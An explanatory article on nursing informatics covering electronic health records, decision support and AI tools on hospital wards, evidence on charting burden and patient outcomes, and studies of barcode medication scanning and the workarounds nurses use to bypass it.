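# Nursing informatics: electronic records, decision support and AI in nursing work, and their effects on patient safety

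## What is nursing informatics, and which technologies does a nurse use during a shift?

Nursing informatics is the nursing specialty concerned with how nurses record information, how software stores and processes it, and how it gets back to the bedside in time to help a patient. The American Nurses Association's *Nursing Informatics*, which sets out the specialty's scope and standards in the United States, defines it as a specialty that "transforms data into needed information" and uses technology to make care safer, fairer and better. An earlier, plainer definition from 1985, which appears in *The Role of Nursing Informatics on Promoting Quality of Health Care*, amounts to using information technology in whatever nurses do, whether teaching, managing or caring for patients.

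An informatics nurse is a registered nurse with experience or interest in this field. The association reserves the title "informatics nurse specialist" for nurses with graduate training in it. Informatics nurses do most of their work out of patients' sight. The health technology association HIMSS surveyed 1,118 of them in October and November 2022 for its *2023 Nursing Informatics Workforce Survey* (2023), and 62% worked for a hospital or health system. Respondents could choose up to five main responsibilities, and the most common were installing new systems (41%), improving existing ones (35%) and managing projects (30%). Only 11% thought their employer valued them for work on AI in nursing care, though that share has probably changed, since OpenAI released ChatGPT just as the survey closed.

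In one of the association's examples, an informatics specialist checks a hospital's alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She pulls data from the hospital's records to see whether the alert goes off under the conditions its designers intended. Then she has to find out whether the calculation behind it identifies the patients who are really at risk, because an alert can go off as designed and still flag the wrong patients.

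### From punched cards to AI

Nursing informatics is older than its name. Florence Nightingale used statistics on disease in the British Army to argue for better hospitals. By the 1950s, according to the Royal College of Nursing's *The Digital Revolution* (2026), researchers were using punched cards, which date from the 1890 US census, to study nursing questions such as responses to pain. Computers came into nursing in the same decade. *Nursing Informatics and Undergraduate Nursing Curricula* reports that five papers at the first world conference on medical informatics, held in Stockholm in 1974, were about nursing. By then, universities were building electronic patient records for hospitals. *Information Technology in Critical Care* lists early examples, including systems at Utah, Duke and Harvard. The American Nurses Association recognised the specialty in 1992, published its first statement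 of scope in 1994 and added standards of practice in 1995.

Paper records lasted much longer than those dates suggest. British family doctors commonly had computers from the 1980s, but the country's public hospitals only began to go fully digital in 2002. Once charts were electronic, software could read them as well as store them. In *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, Cato, McGrow and Rossetti (2020) attribute the recent rise of AI in health care partly to the quantity of data in these records, along with more computing power and better algorithms. When they wrote, many hospitals' records already had AI-based sepsis alerts. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, came later. In *AI Comes for Nursing* (2026), Wells and Park list the AI tools that a nurse now meets in a typical day. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research group critical of the AI industry.

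### One night on a ward

A hypothetical nurse works on a medical ward from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. Wells and Park also open with an invented nurse, whose night they put together from the experiences of real nurses. Their nurse deals with at least eight kinds of AI during her shift.

Before a nurse arrives for her shift, scheduling software works out how many nurses the ward needs and who they will be. Wells and Park describe a nurse who was assigned to a night she had asked not to work, and who spent a week failing to find anyone with the power to overrule the schedule.

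At seven the night nurse takes over from the day nurse and opens the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which the hospital keeps each patient's chart, orders, results and notes. On her first round she measures temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure and enters them in the flowsheet, a grid in the EHR with times as columns and observations as rows. In an example from the American Nurses Association, the numbers 28, 68, 94, 98 and 110 mean nothing as a bare list, but with labels they become a temperature of 98°F, a pulse of 94, 28 breaths a minute and a blood pressure of 110/68. The nurse then has to interpret the readings for the particular patient, since 28 breaths a minute is worryingly fast for an adult but not for a newborn, and decide what to do. Informatics textbooks call these four steps data, information, knowledge and wisdom. Filling in the flowsheet takes time,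 and "documentation burden" is the term for charting beyond what care requires and the strain it causes.

The nurse next gives the nine o'clock medicines. An electronic medication record shows each drug, its dose and when it is due. In barcode medication administration, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug package. Software checks both against the order and displays a warning if they don't match. Dismissing a warning or going past a software block is called an override. A workaround gets the task done but skips a step the designers meant to enforce. For example, a nurse might scan a spare wristband label at the desk instead of the one on the patient's arm.

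An alarm is a signal from a bedside device, such as a heart monitor, while an alert is a message from the EHR or a decision-support tool, usually shown on a screen. People often confuse the two terms. Both kinds of warning can wear staff down. Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to warnings after exposure to many that needed no action.

Around midnight a sepsis alert opens on the nurse's screen, and the patient list shows a coloured marker beside one name. The marker comes from an early warning system, a score or model that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating soon. Remote colleagues may also contact her. In Wells and Park's story, a "virtual nurse", whose name and location the ward nurse never learns, interrupts her while she is with one patient to send her to another who might fall.

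Towards the end of a night shift, the nurse documents the care she has given. Some hospitals have ambient documentation, AI that records speech at the bedside and drafts chart entries for the nurse to approve. Other software drafts handoff notes or discharge instructions. She has to check and correct these drafts, and that role carries two risks. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Deskilling happens more slowly, as a nurse loses a skill because she relies on a tool to do the task for her.

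### Four kinds of decision support

The sepsis alert, the coloured marker and the drug warning are all clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific advice, a warning or a risk score at the point of care. Cato and colleagues distinguish this from AI, which can drive decision support but often doesn't. How the software produces its output matters to nurses because it determines what they can check.

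The oldest method of decision support is a fixed rule, written in advance, such as one that shows a warning if a patient takes drug A and a doctor orders drug B. The nurse can check the whole warning, including whether the patient is really taking drug A and whether the interaction matters at this dose. But the software does nothing in situations that no rule covers, and it often gives warnings when a rule applies but the patient is not in danger.

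Experts also design point scores, deciding how many points each observation earns. The Braden scale estimates the risk of pressure injury (damage to skin and tissue from lying or sitting too long in one position). The nurse rates six things, including mobility, moisture and nutrition, and a *low* total means high risk. The Modified Early Warning Score gives points for abnormal pulse, breathing, blood pressure, temperature and alertness, and a high total is bad. In the usual version, the adult with 28 breaths a minute gets two points for breathing and, if alert, none for the other readings. That is well below the four or five at which hospitals commonly call for help. A nurse who thinks this patient looks ill can redo the sum in her head, see why it is so low, and call anyway, but she can't tell from the bedside whether the experts chose the right cut-offs.

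A machine learning program finds patterns in the records of past patients and uses them to calculate a new patient's risk, rather than adding up points that people have set. Wells and Park leave the Braden scale and the Modified Early Warning Score out of their inventory of AI because neither learns from data. CONCERN, a system that Cato and Rossetti helped to develop, uses machine learning to calculate a patient's risk of deterioration from the content and pattern of nurses' charting, on the idea that nurses document differently when a patient worries them. It shows the result as green, yellow or red. Its developers tuned it for the yellow group because clinicians said they could easily spot the sickest and healthiest patients unaided.

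A nurse cannot redo that calculation, but she can check that the input data are correct and up to date. CONCERN also has a page showing the factors that contributed most to the current colour. The page is useful for understanding why a patient is red, but the nurse has to go and look at the patient to judge whether red is correct.

Generative models produce new text from statistical patterns in the huge amounts of writing used to train them. They can produce a fluent sentence about something that never happened, which people in the field call a hallucination. The reasoning behind a draft is harder to inspect than a rule or a point score, but the draft itself can be the easiest output to check if the nurse was in the room, because she knows whether the patient complained of chest pain. If the text summarises forty pages of other people's notes, she has to read those pages to check it, which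 takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

Marc Benoy, chief nursing information officer at Summa Health in Ohio, similarly argued in Becker's Health IT (2026) that the word "AI" hides the difference between risk scores and generative tools. Any safety gains his organisation could measure had come from established decision support and risk scores, which are predictable enough for a hospital to test and monitor. It was not using generative AI in bedside nursing.

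### Counting right and wrong warnings

Testing a warning tool means counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early warning system covers 1,000 patients and that 50 of them deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Although both figures are high, only 40 of the 135 warnings are right. This share, called the positive predictive value, is about 30%, so about seven warnings in ten send the nurse to a patient who was not getting worse. If fewer patients deteriorated, the share would drop even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

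A vendor's figures come from other hospitals' patients, so a hospital that wants its own figures can do a silent run. It runs the tool on current patients with the output hidden from staff, then compares the warnings with what happened. If nurses saw the warnings, they might prevent the predicted events, and correct warnings would then look like false alarms.

### How many nurses use AI

For Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos asked 152 US nurses how often they used generative AI at work. The nurses came from online panels and were surveyed between 11 and 14 March 2026. Thirty-two per cent said they used it several times a day, up from 16% a year earlier, and 44% used it at least once a day. The share who never used it at work fell from 34% to 18%.

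Thirty-two per cent of 152 is about 49 people, and chance alone could move the figure about seven points either way. Wolters Kluwer, which sponsored the survey, sells information software to health professionals. People who join online panels may also adopt new software sooner than their colleagues. The earlier wave covered a broader mix of professions, including pharmacists and medical librarians (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). These factors probably do not explain the whole doubling, but the exact numbers should be treated with caution.

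Other surveys put use both lower and higher. The *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026), from Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals hire nurses, found that 44% of nurses use AI at work, up from 15% in 2025. This figure covers any use, while the 44% from Ipsos covered only daily use. The sample was also much larger, at 2,240 US nurses, according to EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* (2026). The publisher Elsevier polled 692 nurses as part of a survey across 118 countries and found that 41% used AI, against 57% of physicians, as reported in TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* found that more than three-quarters of US nurses use AI in their daily work at some level, though only about a tenth are heavy users. Much of this spread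 probably comes from the wording of the questions and from who answered.

The survey results are more consistent on how nurses use AI. In the Ipsos sample, the most common uses were summarising medical literature or data (43%), writing patient education material (41%) and checking drug interactions (37%), while 29% drafted handoffs, discharge summaries or notes. In Incredible Health's survey, documentation and patient education tied at 37%, and only 13% used AI for clinical decision support. About two-thirds of the AI users in that survey used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 34% used tools made for health care.

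Much of this is software that nurses choose to use themselves, which may be how use can climb so fast while a hospital like Benoy's has no generative AI in its bedside systems. Questions about GenAI can also miss other AI that nurses work with. A nurse whose EHR uses a machine-learning model to recalculate a sepsis score all night can truthfully answer "never" when asked about GenAI.

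## What have electronic records done to nurses' time and to patients?

Most of the tools the night nurse used run on the EHR. In the United States, federal incentives led nearly every hospital to adopt one. Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, began paying hospitals that adopted electronic records and made "meaningful use" of them. Hospitals that had not done so by 2015 faced lower payments. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (Jacques, Will and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.3% of hospitals adopted electronic records.

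### From the team desk to the bedside

Schenk, Schleyer and colleagues, in *Impact of Adoption of a Comprehensive Electronic Health Record on Nursing Work*, measured the change in nurses' work at a 446-bed hospital in the western United States. In 2014, observers with tablets followed randomly chosen nurses on three units (general medical and surgical, heart monitoring, and intensive care). They did the same in 2015, a year after the hospital adopted its new system.

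The old system was already partly electronic. On two of the three units, nurses typed most of their notes and flowsheets, but in a shared team area because the patient rooms had no computers. The new system came with a computer in every room. Doctors now typed orders directly into the system, nurses scanned barcodes before giving medicines, and heart monitors and ventilators sent their readings to the chart automatically.

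After the switch, the share of observed time that nurses spent in the team area fell from half to 35%, and the share of their medication charting done in the patient's room rose from 4% to 74%. Copying out and managing orders fell from 3.4% of their time to 1.4%, and giving reports on patients fell from 6.7% to 2.9%. Writing notes rose from 18.7% to 21.4%, and reading the chart rose from 6.0% to 7.5%.

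More time in the room did not necessarily mean more time with the patient, because nurses now did a fifth of their note-writing there, twice the earlier share. Around 40 nurses also answered a survey, before and after, about how well they felt able to care for patients. Scores fell on 24 of its 30 items, though only four of the drops were statistically significant. Yet the observers recorded a rise in emotional support for patients and families, from 0.9% of nurses' time to 4.8%, which a computer system is unlikely to have caused. Four observers did the first round and seven did the second, and they may have classified tasks differently. The significance tests for the timings also treat every observed minute as independent, although many came from the same nurse, so the smaller changes are less certain than the published statistics suggest.

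### How much of a shift goes on charting?

*Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (2018) counted the flowsheet entries that nurses made by hand. Nurses averaged 631 to 875 entries per 12-hour shift on acute wards and 633 to 689 in intensive care, or about one a minute. The count excludes readings that devices sent automatically, which made up only 5% to 20% of all entries.

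The number of entries doesn't show how long documentation takes, because an entry can be a single click. According to the EHR vendor's log for February 2023, nurses at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system with almost 10,000 nurses, spent an average of 31.11% of a 12-hour shift in flowsheets, or about three and three-quarter hours. In discussion groups the same month, nurses there estimated that documentation took 10% to 50% of their shift, and many thought the amount was about right.

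Part of this spread comes from how EHR time is measured. NYU Langone's log tracks clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and mouse movements, but researchers using any log have to decide how to count the gaps between actions. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, used logs from a hospital in St Louis. They counted any gap of up to five minutes as time in the EHR and dropped longer ones. Under that rule, four minutes spent turning a patient between clicks counts as EHR time, while six minutes spent reading a long history without touching the mouse does not.

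The St Louis nurses spent a median of 34% of their shift on all their EHR work, and NYU Langone's nurses spent almost as much on flowsheets alone. It seems more likely that the two logs measure time differently than that charting is heavier in New York.

A human observer can see when a nurse is turning a patient, but estimates of documentation time depend heavily on how observers categorize each task. In Schenk and colleagues' second round, writing notes took 21% of nurses' time, or 26% with medication charting included and 33% with chart reading as well. Observers in a Welsh hospital put documentation at only 10.6%, but, according to *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals*, they counted some charting as "admin and clerical", "handover" and "observing physical symptoms".

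Nurses' own estimates depend on memory and, in discussion groups, on what colleagues have just said. *Nursing documentation and its relationship with perceived nursing workload* gives a figure of 40% for the Netherlands, based on what staff reported. It also gives 17% for Britain, 26% for Canada and 25% to 41% for the United States, but we cannot tell how much of the variation is due to differences between the countries and how much to differences in method. Xie, Liu and He (2026) reviewed the research in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* and concluded that no single percentage is defensible.

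To isolate the effect of the EHR, researchers have to measure paper and electronic charting with the same method. Yee and colleagues did this in a time-and-motion study described by Schenk and colleagues. Nurses spent about 19% of their time on documentation in hospitals with an EHR, not significantly different from the share in hospitals without one. In another study, documentation time in an intensive care unit fell by almost 10% after a new information system arrived, while in Schenk and colleagues' hospital note-writing rose by nearly three percentage points. Paper charts evidently took up a good part of the shift too. However, Yee's team compared different hospitals, and EHRs have brought in new documentation requirements over the years, so a current system might do worse against paper.

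### Where the extra charting comes from

Nurses and doctors need much of what goes into the chart, so not all charting time is a burden. *The Six Domains of Burden* (Sengstack, Adrian and colleagues, 2020), a position paper of the American Nursing Informatics Association, sorts excess charting by its source. The examples are American, but most have counterparts elsewhere.

| Source | Cause | Example | Who could reduce it |
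|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement | Insurers' conditions for payment | Paperwork to get an insurer's approval before treatment | Insurers |
| Regulatory | Rules of accreditors and state agencies | New charting after a serious incident, without a full analysis of what caused it | Accreditors and regulators |
| Quality | Demands for proof of good care | Data for a national database of nursing quality measures | Insurers, regulators, hospital quality departments |
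| Usability | Poor screen design | One template for every unit, whatever its work | EHR vendors, hospital IT departments |
| Interoperability | Systems that do not share data | Retyping facts that another system already holds | Vendors, standards bodies, hospitals |
| Self-imposed | The hospital's own habits | Extra entries for fear of a lawsuit | The hospital |

The categories overlap, since a badly designed screen slows every required entry, whoever requires it. Sengstack and colleagues argue that hospitals also misread regulators' standards, adding a field for each one when many need no written entry. They want hospitals to get better at refusing staff requests for new fields.

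Trimming the chart is hard while staff believe that if care wasn't documented, it wasn't done. For *Voices From the Frontline*, Alghamdi, Albloushi and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine nurses from Saudi teaching hospitals, and most of them held this view. Three of the nine charted only on paper, so the belief does not depend on having an EHR. Nurses also had reasons to document beyond legal protection. One explained that she needs the entry because, when she is busy, she may forget whether she has raised the rate of an infusion of Syntocinon, a drug used in labour. A field that a manager sees as legal cover may be one that nurses rely on during a busy shift.

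### Trimming the chart at NYU Langone

NYU Langone began trimming nurses' charting during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it required them to chart only critical assessments. In 2021 it set up working groups of bedside nurses to identify the parts of the EHR that burdened them, and informatics staff searched the data for flowsheet rows that nurses rarely used. In three phases, the hospital system removed charting tasks with little meaning, redesigned the flowsheets, and merged similar sections for drains and for the tubes that go into blood vessels.

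Afterwards the project team advertised discussion groups in a newsletter that goes to about 8,000 nurses. Fifty signed up and 20 took part. Most reported some benefit. One liked being able to see when a colleague had last changed a dressing, and another said she usually finished her baseline charting in five minutes.

Eight of the 20 nurses still had to record the same finding in several places, such as a patient's position or the state of the skin. One had to answer a question about Covid vaccination when the answer was already on the patient's summary screen. Some lists were in alphabetical order and others ran from head to toe. A nurse who cared for patients by telephone used flowsheets designed for patients seen in person.

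Nurses also had to complete a mouth assessment for every patient, although hospital policy called for it only in patients on a ventilator or with a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck). After the discussions, the hospital system limited the form to those patients. The extra assessments were a self-imposed burden in Sengstack and colleagues' sense, and nobody outside the organisation had to agree to the change.

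Jacques and colleagues give no flowsheet time from before the redesign, so we can't tell from the 31.11% figure whether the three phases saved any. The nurses were volunteers who spoke to members of the project team, and a few had joined after the changes and had nothing to compare them with. An earlier flowsheet redesign that Jacques and colleagues cite saved an average of ten minutes a shift, which would be less than 5% of the time nurses at NYU Langone spend in flowsheets.

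### Do nurses who chart more leave sooner?

If charting wears nurses down, those who spend the most time in the EHR might be the most likely to quit. Xia and colleagues tested this with 432 nurses on the medical and surgical units of the St Louis hospital in 2022, 84 of whom left that year. For each nurse who left, they took six weeks of log data ending six weeks before the departure date, to avoid picking up the habits of someone who had already decided to go. For each nurse who stayed, they took six weeks at random.

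Nurses who left and nurses who stayed spent almost the same time in the EHR, with a median of 257 minutes a shift for those who left and 261 for those who stayed. Both groups opened a similar number of charts, and documentation made up about 6% of their logged actions.

The groups differed in the share of their EHR actions that involved giving medicines. Xia and colleagues compared a nurse at the 25th percentile for this share (6.65%) with one at the 75th (11.98%), adjusting for age, experience, shifts and overall EHR use. The second nurse had 2.2 times the odds of leaving (95% confidence interval 1.36 to 3.54). If the first nurse had the average 19% chance of leaving, the second's would be about 35%.

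The researchers had no direct measure of how sick the patients were. Sicker patients need more medicines, so the medication share may simply indicate which nurses had the hardest assignments. The data also did not distinguish nurses who resigned from those who lost their jobs or whose contracts ended.

Nurses who responded to more alerts were less likely to leave (odds ratio 0.48). Xia and colleagues suggest that a few important alerts may help nurses organise their work. But the comparison is between 0.09% and 0.27% of actions, and the typical nurse dealt with only one or two of these alerts a shift, so the alerts could easily reflect some difference between patients that the logs don't capture. The nurses were also young, with a median age of 27, and came from one hospital. The model would need testing in other hospitals before being used to predict which nurses will leave them.

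### Where the paper chart stays

The American and European studies mostly concern hospitals that could afford to replace paper. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Nurses and Nursing Care* (Osman, Asah-Ofori and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies from low- and middle-income countries, published between 2015 and 2024. Many nurses found information easier to retrieve and the records more legible and complete. But some hospitals, including some in Kenya and Botswana, kept paper charts alongside the electronic ones, so their nurses wrote everything twice. Other hospitals had too few computers, or their systems were slow or went down.

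Electronic records have had mixed effects on nurses' time. Among Palestinian nurses, average documentation time fell from 8.48 minutes to 5.50, but a time-and-motion study in Kenya found that nurses spent significantly less time on direct patient care because of the electronic health record.

Much of the remaining evidence is opinion. Of the 41 studies, 32 did not use validated instruments, and some of the percentages are easy to misread. For example, Osman and colleagues cite one Turkish study for both a 57.7% improvement in documentation efficiency and a 42.3% increase in documentation time. The two figures add up to 100%, so they are probably the shares of nurses who gave opposite answers to a survey question, not measures of time saved or lost. Only nine of the studies came from sub-Saharan Africa, where double charting and equipment shortages may well be worst.

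### Did patients do better?

The time nurses spend typing would be easier to justify if patients did better with electronic records. Researchers can rarely assign hospitals randomly to paper or electronic records, so most compare hospitals before and after the switch.

Staff worry most about the weeks just after a system goes live, because everyone is slow and the old routines have gone. Michael Barnett and colleagues studied that period in the *BMJ*, comparing Medicare patients at 17 US hospitals that had each switched on a known day in 2011 or 2012 with those at 399 control hospitals in the same areas. Healthcare Dive reported that 30-day mortality at the 17 hospitals was 6.74% before the switch and 7.15% after it.

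That rise alone shows little, since death rates also change with the season and the mix of patients. The researchers therefore compared the change at the switching hospitals with the change at the controls over the same period (a difference-in-differences analysis). According to Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears*, they found no difference in deaths, safety events or readmissions, even among sicker patients or in hospitals that switched directly from paper. This is good evidence against a large harm at the typical hospital but weaker evidence against a small one, because 17 hospitals is a small sample and the unadjusted rise, if the switch had caused it, would have meant four extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

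Some hospitals have had much worse results. Barnett and colleagues, in a passage that HealthExec quotes, mention one where mortality reportedly more than doubled. One hospital's figures can't show whether the cause was the software, the way staff introduced it, or a change in the patients. Harm can also come long after the first weeks. In a federal survey that Healthcare Dive describes, 59% of hospitals had an unplanned EHR outage in 2014, and about a quarter of those delayed patient care as a result.

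Over a longer period the effects look small. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared the two years before adoption with the two years after at 708 hospitals between 2000 and 2007. Stays became 0.11 days (under three hours) shorter and 30-day mortality was 0.18 per cent lower, but 30-day readmissions rose by 0.19 per cent.

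Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care*, studied patients in six US states. Patients in hospitals with a full EHR had the lowest rates of death, readmission and safety problems, but this advantage did not hold up after the researchers adjusted for other differences among patients and hospitals. Adopting an EHR between 2008 and 2011 also brought no measurable improvement.

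A 2024 systematic review, *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, tallies 54 results from hospitals and primary care. Mortality fell significantly in 23 of them, did not change significantly in 29 and rose significantly in two. Favourable results were more common in studies of "electronic medical records" (14 of 22), a term that usually means one organisation's own charts, than in studies of "electronic health records" (9 of 32), which usually means charts that several organisations can share. Both unfavourable results were in the second group. This kind of tally counts a small, weak study the same as a large, careful one.

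The term "electronic records" covers very different software. A hospital that adopted a basic electronic chart in 2003 and one that installed order entry, barcode scanning and automatic warnings in 2015 both count as adopters, although the second changed far more of the steps between a doctor's order and the patient's treatment.

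## Does barcode scanning prevent medication errors, and why do nurses bypass it?

Barcode medication administration goes further than an electronic chart because the software checks a treatment before the patient receives it. This check matters because a pharmacist may spot a doctor's wrong dose, but usually nobody is left to notice when a nurse hands over the wrong tablet. According to van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, errors occur in about 19% of the doses that hospital staff give or should have given. Most do no damage; in British research he cites, between 0.6% and 21% of the errors that reached patients caused harm.

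American hospitals adopted barcode scanning quickly. In a 2014 survey of 325 US hospitals, 93.7% used it, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence briefings on interventions to improve medication safety* (2021).

### One dose, step by step

Suppose a doctor orders a 20 mg tablet for the patient in bed 12, due at nine in the evening. The order goes into the EHR, a pharmacist usually reviews it, and it appears on the nurse's medication list without anyone having to copy it out, which prevents copying errors. But the software checks everything else against this order. If the doctor chose the wrong drug or opened the wrong patient's chart, every later scan will confirm the mistake, unless a separate rule for allergies or drug interactions catches it.

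At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband. This catches the error if the nurse is at the wrong bed or has the wrong chart open, as long as the patient is wearing the correct band.

The nurse then scans the package, though some hospitals do this before scanning the wristband. The code identifies the drug, its strength and its form, and the software compares these with the patient's orders. It can catch the wrong drug, the wrong strength, a dose that is not yet due or a drug that the doctor has since stopped. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) describes a nurse in a London hospital who had picked up tablets of co-amoxiclav, an antibiotic, when the doctor had prescribed the injection. The scan showed the mismatch and she corrected it.

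The scanner reads only the label, so the codes still match if a nurse draws twice the right amount from a vial, or injects in seconds a drug that should run in over an hour. For this reason, a Dutch study protocol, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues' *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), excludes preparation errors from its count.

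After an alert, the nurse can fetch the right drug or override the alert and enter a reason. Lichtner and Dowding point out in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the check protects the patient only if the nurse finishes it before giving the drug and does it for one patient at a time. A nurse who scans three patients' tablets in a batch can still mix them up on the way to the beds.

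Finally, the software records the dose so the next nurse can see that the patient has had it. But the record is based on the scan and the nurse's click, so if the patient then spits the tablet out, the chart will show a dose he never took until somebody corrects it. A forgotten dose stays on the list as due, but it produces no mismatch because nobody scans anything.

### How many errors does scanning prevent?

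The best-known evidence comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010), which compared units in one American teaching hospital before and after they began scanning. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses. Not counting early or late doses as errors, they found errors in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it. Two clinicians judged which errors could have harmed the patient, and the rate of those fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Early and late doses fell by 27.3%, but the potential harm from them did not change significantly.

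These reductions are large, but potential harm is a clinician's estimate, and the study did not count patients who were actually injured. It was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The hospital introduced the scanner and the electronic medication record together. Errors in copying out orders fell from 6.1% to zero because of the electronic record, since a scanner doesn't prevent mistakes in copying handwritten orders.

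Barakat and Franklin came closer to isolating the scanner's effect, because both of their London wards already had electronic prescribing and only one had scanning. Nurses checked the identity of 35 of 47 patients (74%) on the ward without scanners and all 43 on the ward with them. Drug rounds averaged 68 minutes on both wards, although nurses on the scanning ward gave more doses per round. But a single student observed only ten mornings on each ward, and the scanning ward had started using scanners only four days before the observations.

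The scanned doses in London produced 14 alerts, and only the co-amoxiclav mix-up was a real error. That is one correction in 243 scans, or about four per 1,000. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar rate at four American hospitals over a full year. Their systems logged 23,828 mismatches after which the user apparently changed course, nearly four per 1,000 scans of a drug or a patient. The agreement may be partly luck, as the London figure rests on a single event. Both rates are far below the 47 fewer errors per 1,000 that Poon and colleagues found. Hospitals and definitions of error differ, but it seems likely that much of that improvement came from the electronic list and more orderly drug rounds rather than from alerts that stopped a nurse from making a mistake.

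Reviews are less encouraging than the 2010 study. *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals* (2014), which included only controlled trials, reports 29% fewer errors when scanning and electronic records were used together (confidence interval 5% to 47%). Van der Veen cites another early review in which three studies found a significant fall in errors and one found a significant rise, mostly in wrong doses and wrong times.

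Many hospitals introduce scanning along with unit-dose dispensing, in which the pharmacy supplies every dose in its own labelled packet. These packets should reduce errors even without scanning, so a study of both at once cannot separate their effects. Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) therefore reviewed studies of scanning in hospitals without unit-dose dispensing, and found only four published up to February 2024. Two gave weak evidence, and one moderate evidence, that scanning reduces some types of error, though some of the reductions were very small. The fourth gave weak evidence that scanning makes wrong-time errors more common.

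Scanning probably does prevent some wrong-patient and wrong-drug errors, since it is designed to catch them and the London nurses checked identity more often when they used it. The halving of potential harm in 2010 probably resulted from a whole package of changes at one well-resourced hospital, so a ward that only buys scanners may not see the same benefit.

### Fifteen ways round the scanner

This assumes that nurses scan as the designers intended. Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They shadowed nurses on drug rounds, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read the systems' logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses skipped steps, for example by scanning a label without reading it first. Some recorded a dose before giving it. Others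 added steps of their own to get around obstacles, and some of these steps created risks.

Staff printed spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorjambs, clipboards, supply cupboards or their own sleeves. Scanning a copy doesn't confirm that the nurse is with the right patient. The scanners were often attached to computer carts that were too bulky for patients' rooms, and real wristbands got soaked, chewed or cut off, while some were under a sleeping patient's blankets. Barakat and Franklin found the same workaround in London twelve years later. Infection-control rules barred the carts from side rooms, so three nurses scanned a sticker from the patient's notes. All three also checked the wristband by eye, which is probably why nothing went wrong.

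When a nurse leaves the medication cart in the corridor, she scans the tablets there, then carries the scanner into the room and scans the patient. If it is the wrong patient, the alert appears on a screen in the corridor, where she can't see it. Nurses left carts outside partly because of their size and partly because of problems with power. After some batteries failed, staff kept the carts plugged into wall sockets all the time, which wore the batteries out faster. One hospital group eventually replaced all its cart batteries.

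Nurses sometimes scan one packet several times instead of scanning each packet once. Suppose a patient needs 200 mg and the pharmacy has sent four 50 mg tablets. If the nurse scans one packet four times, the software cannot detect that another packet contains a different strength, or a different drug in similar packaging. The nurse would not need this shortcut if the pharmacy stocked the dose that doctors usually order. Hospitals disagree about whether it is a shortcut. In two of the four Dutch hospitals in van der Veen and colleagues' protocol, the official procedure was to scan one packet and type in the number of tablets.

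The logs give a rough idea of how often equipment problems led nurses to bypass scanning. In December 2005, nurses in the four East Coast hospitals overrode the check on 10.3% of the medicines they charted, 31,772 in all. For more than three-quarters of these, the recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan, but the logs do not show whether the fault lay in the code, the scanner or something else. Another 16% had a missing or unreadable code. Some codes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Nurses also overrode 4.2% of the checks on patients' identity, and in 60% of those cases the wristband was missing or damaged.

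Nurses wrote these explanations themselves, and it is easy to blame the scanner. A bigger problem for a hospital that relies on its logs is that they miss the worst workarounds. Scanning a copied wristband produces no override and counts towards the ward's scanning rate just as scanning a real one does, so a hospital has to send somebody to watch drug rounds to find out how often this happens.

### Do workarounds lead to errors?

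Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround could cause but did not measure whether it caused them. A Dutch team then tried to measure this. Four of the eight Dutch hospitals that used scanning when the study was planned took part. From 2014 to 2016, three trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on wards for heart and lung disease, geriatrics, internal medicine, neurology, surgery and orthopaedics. The nurses knew they were being observed but not what the students were recording. Afterwards the students compared what they had seen with the doctors' orders and the ward's written scanning procedure, and counted any departure from the procedure as a workaround.

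Two papers report different workaround rates for the same 5,793 doses, given to 1,230 patients. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports workarounds in 66% of doses. The follow-up, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), reports 62.7%.

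Doses given with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). For example, if 10% of doses given without a workaround had an error, about 25% of doses given with one would.

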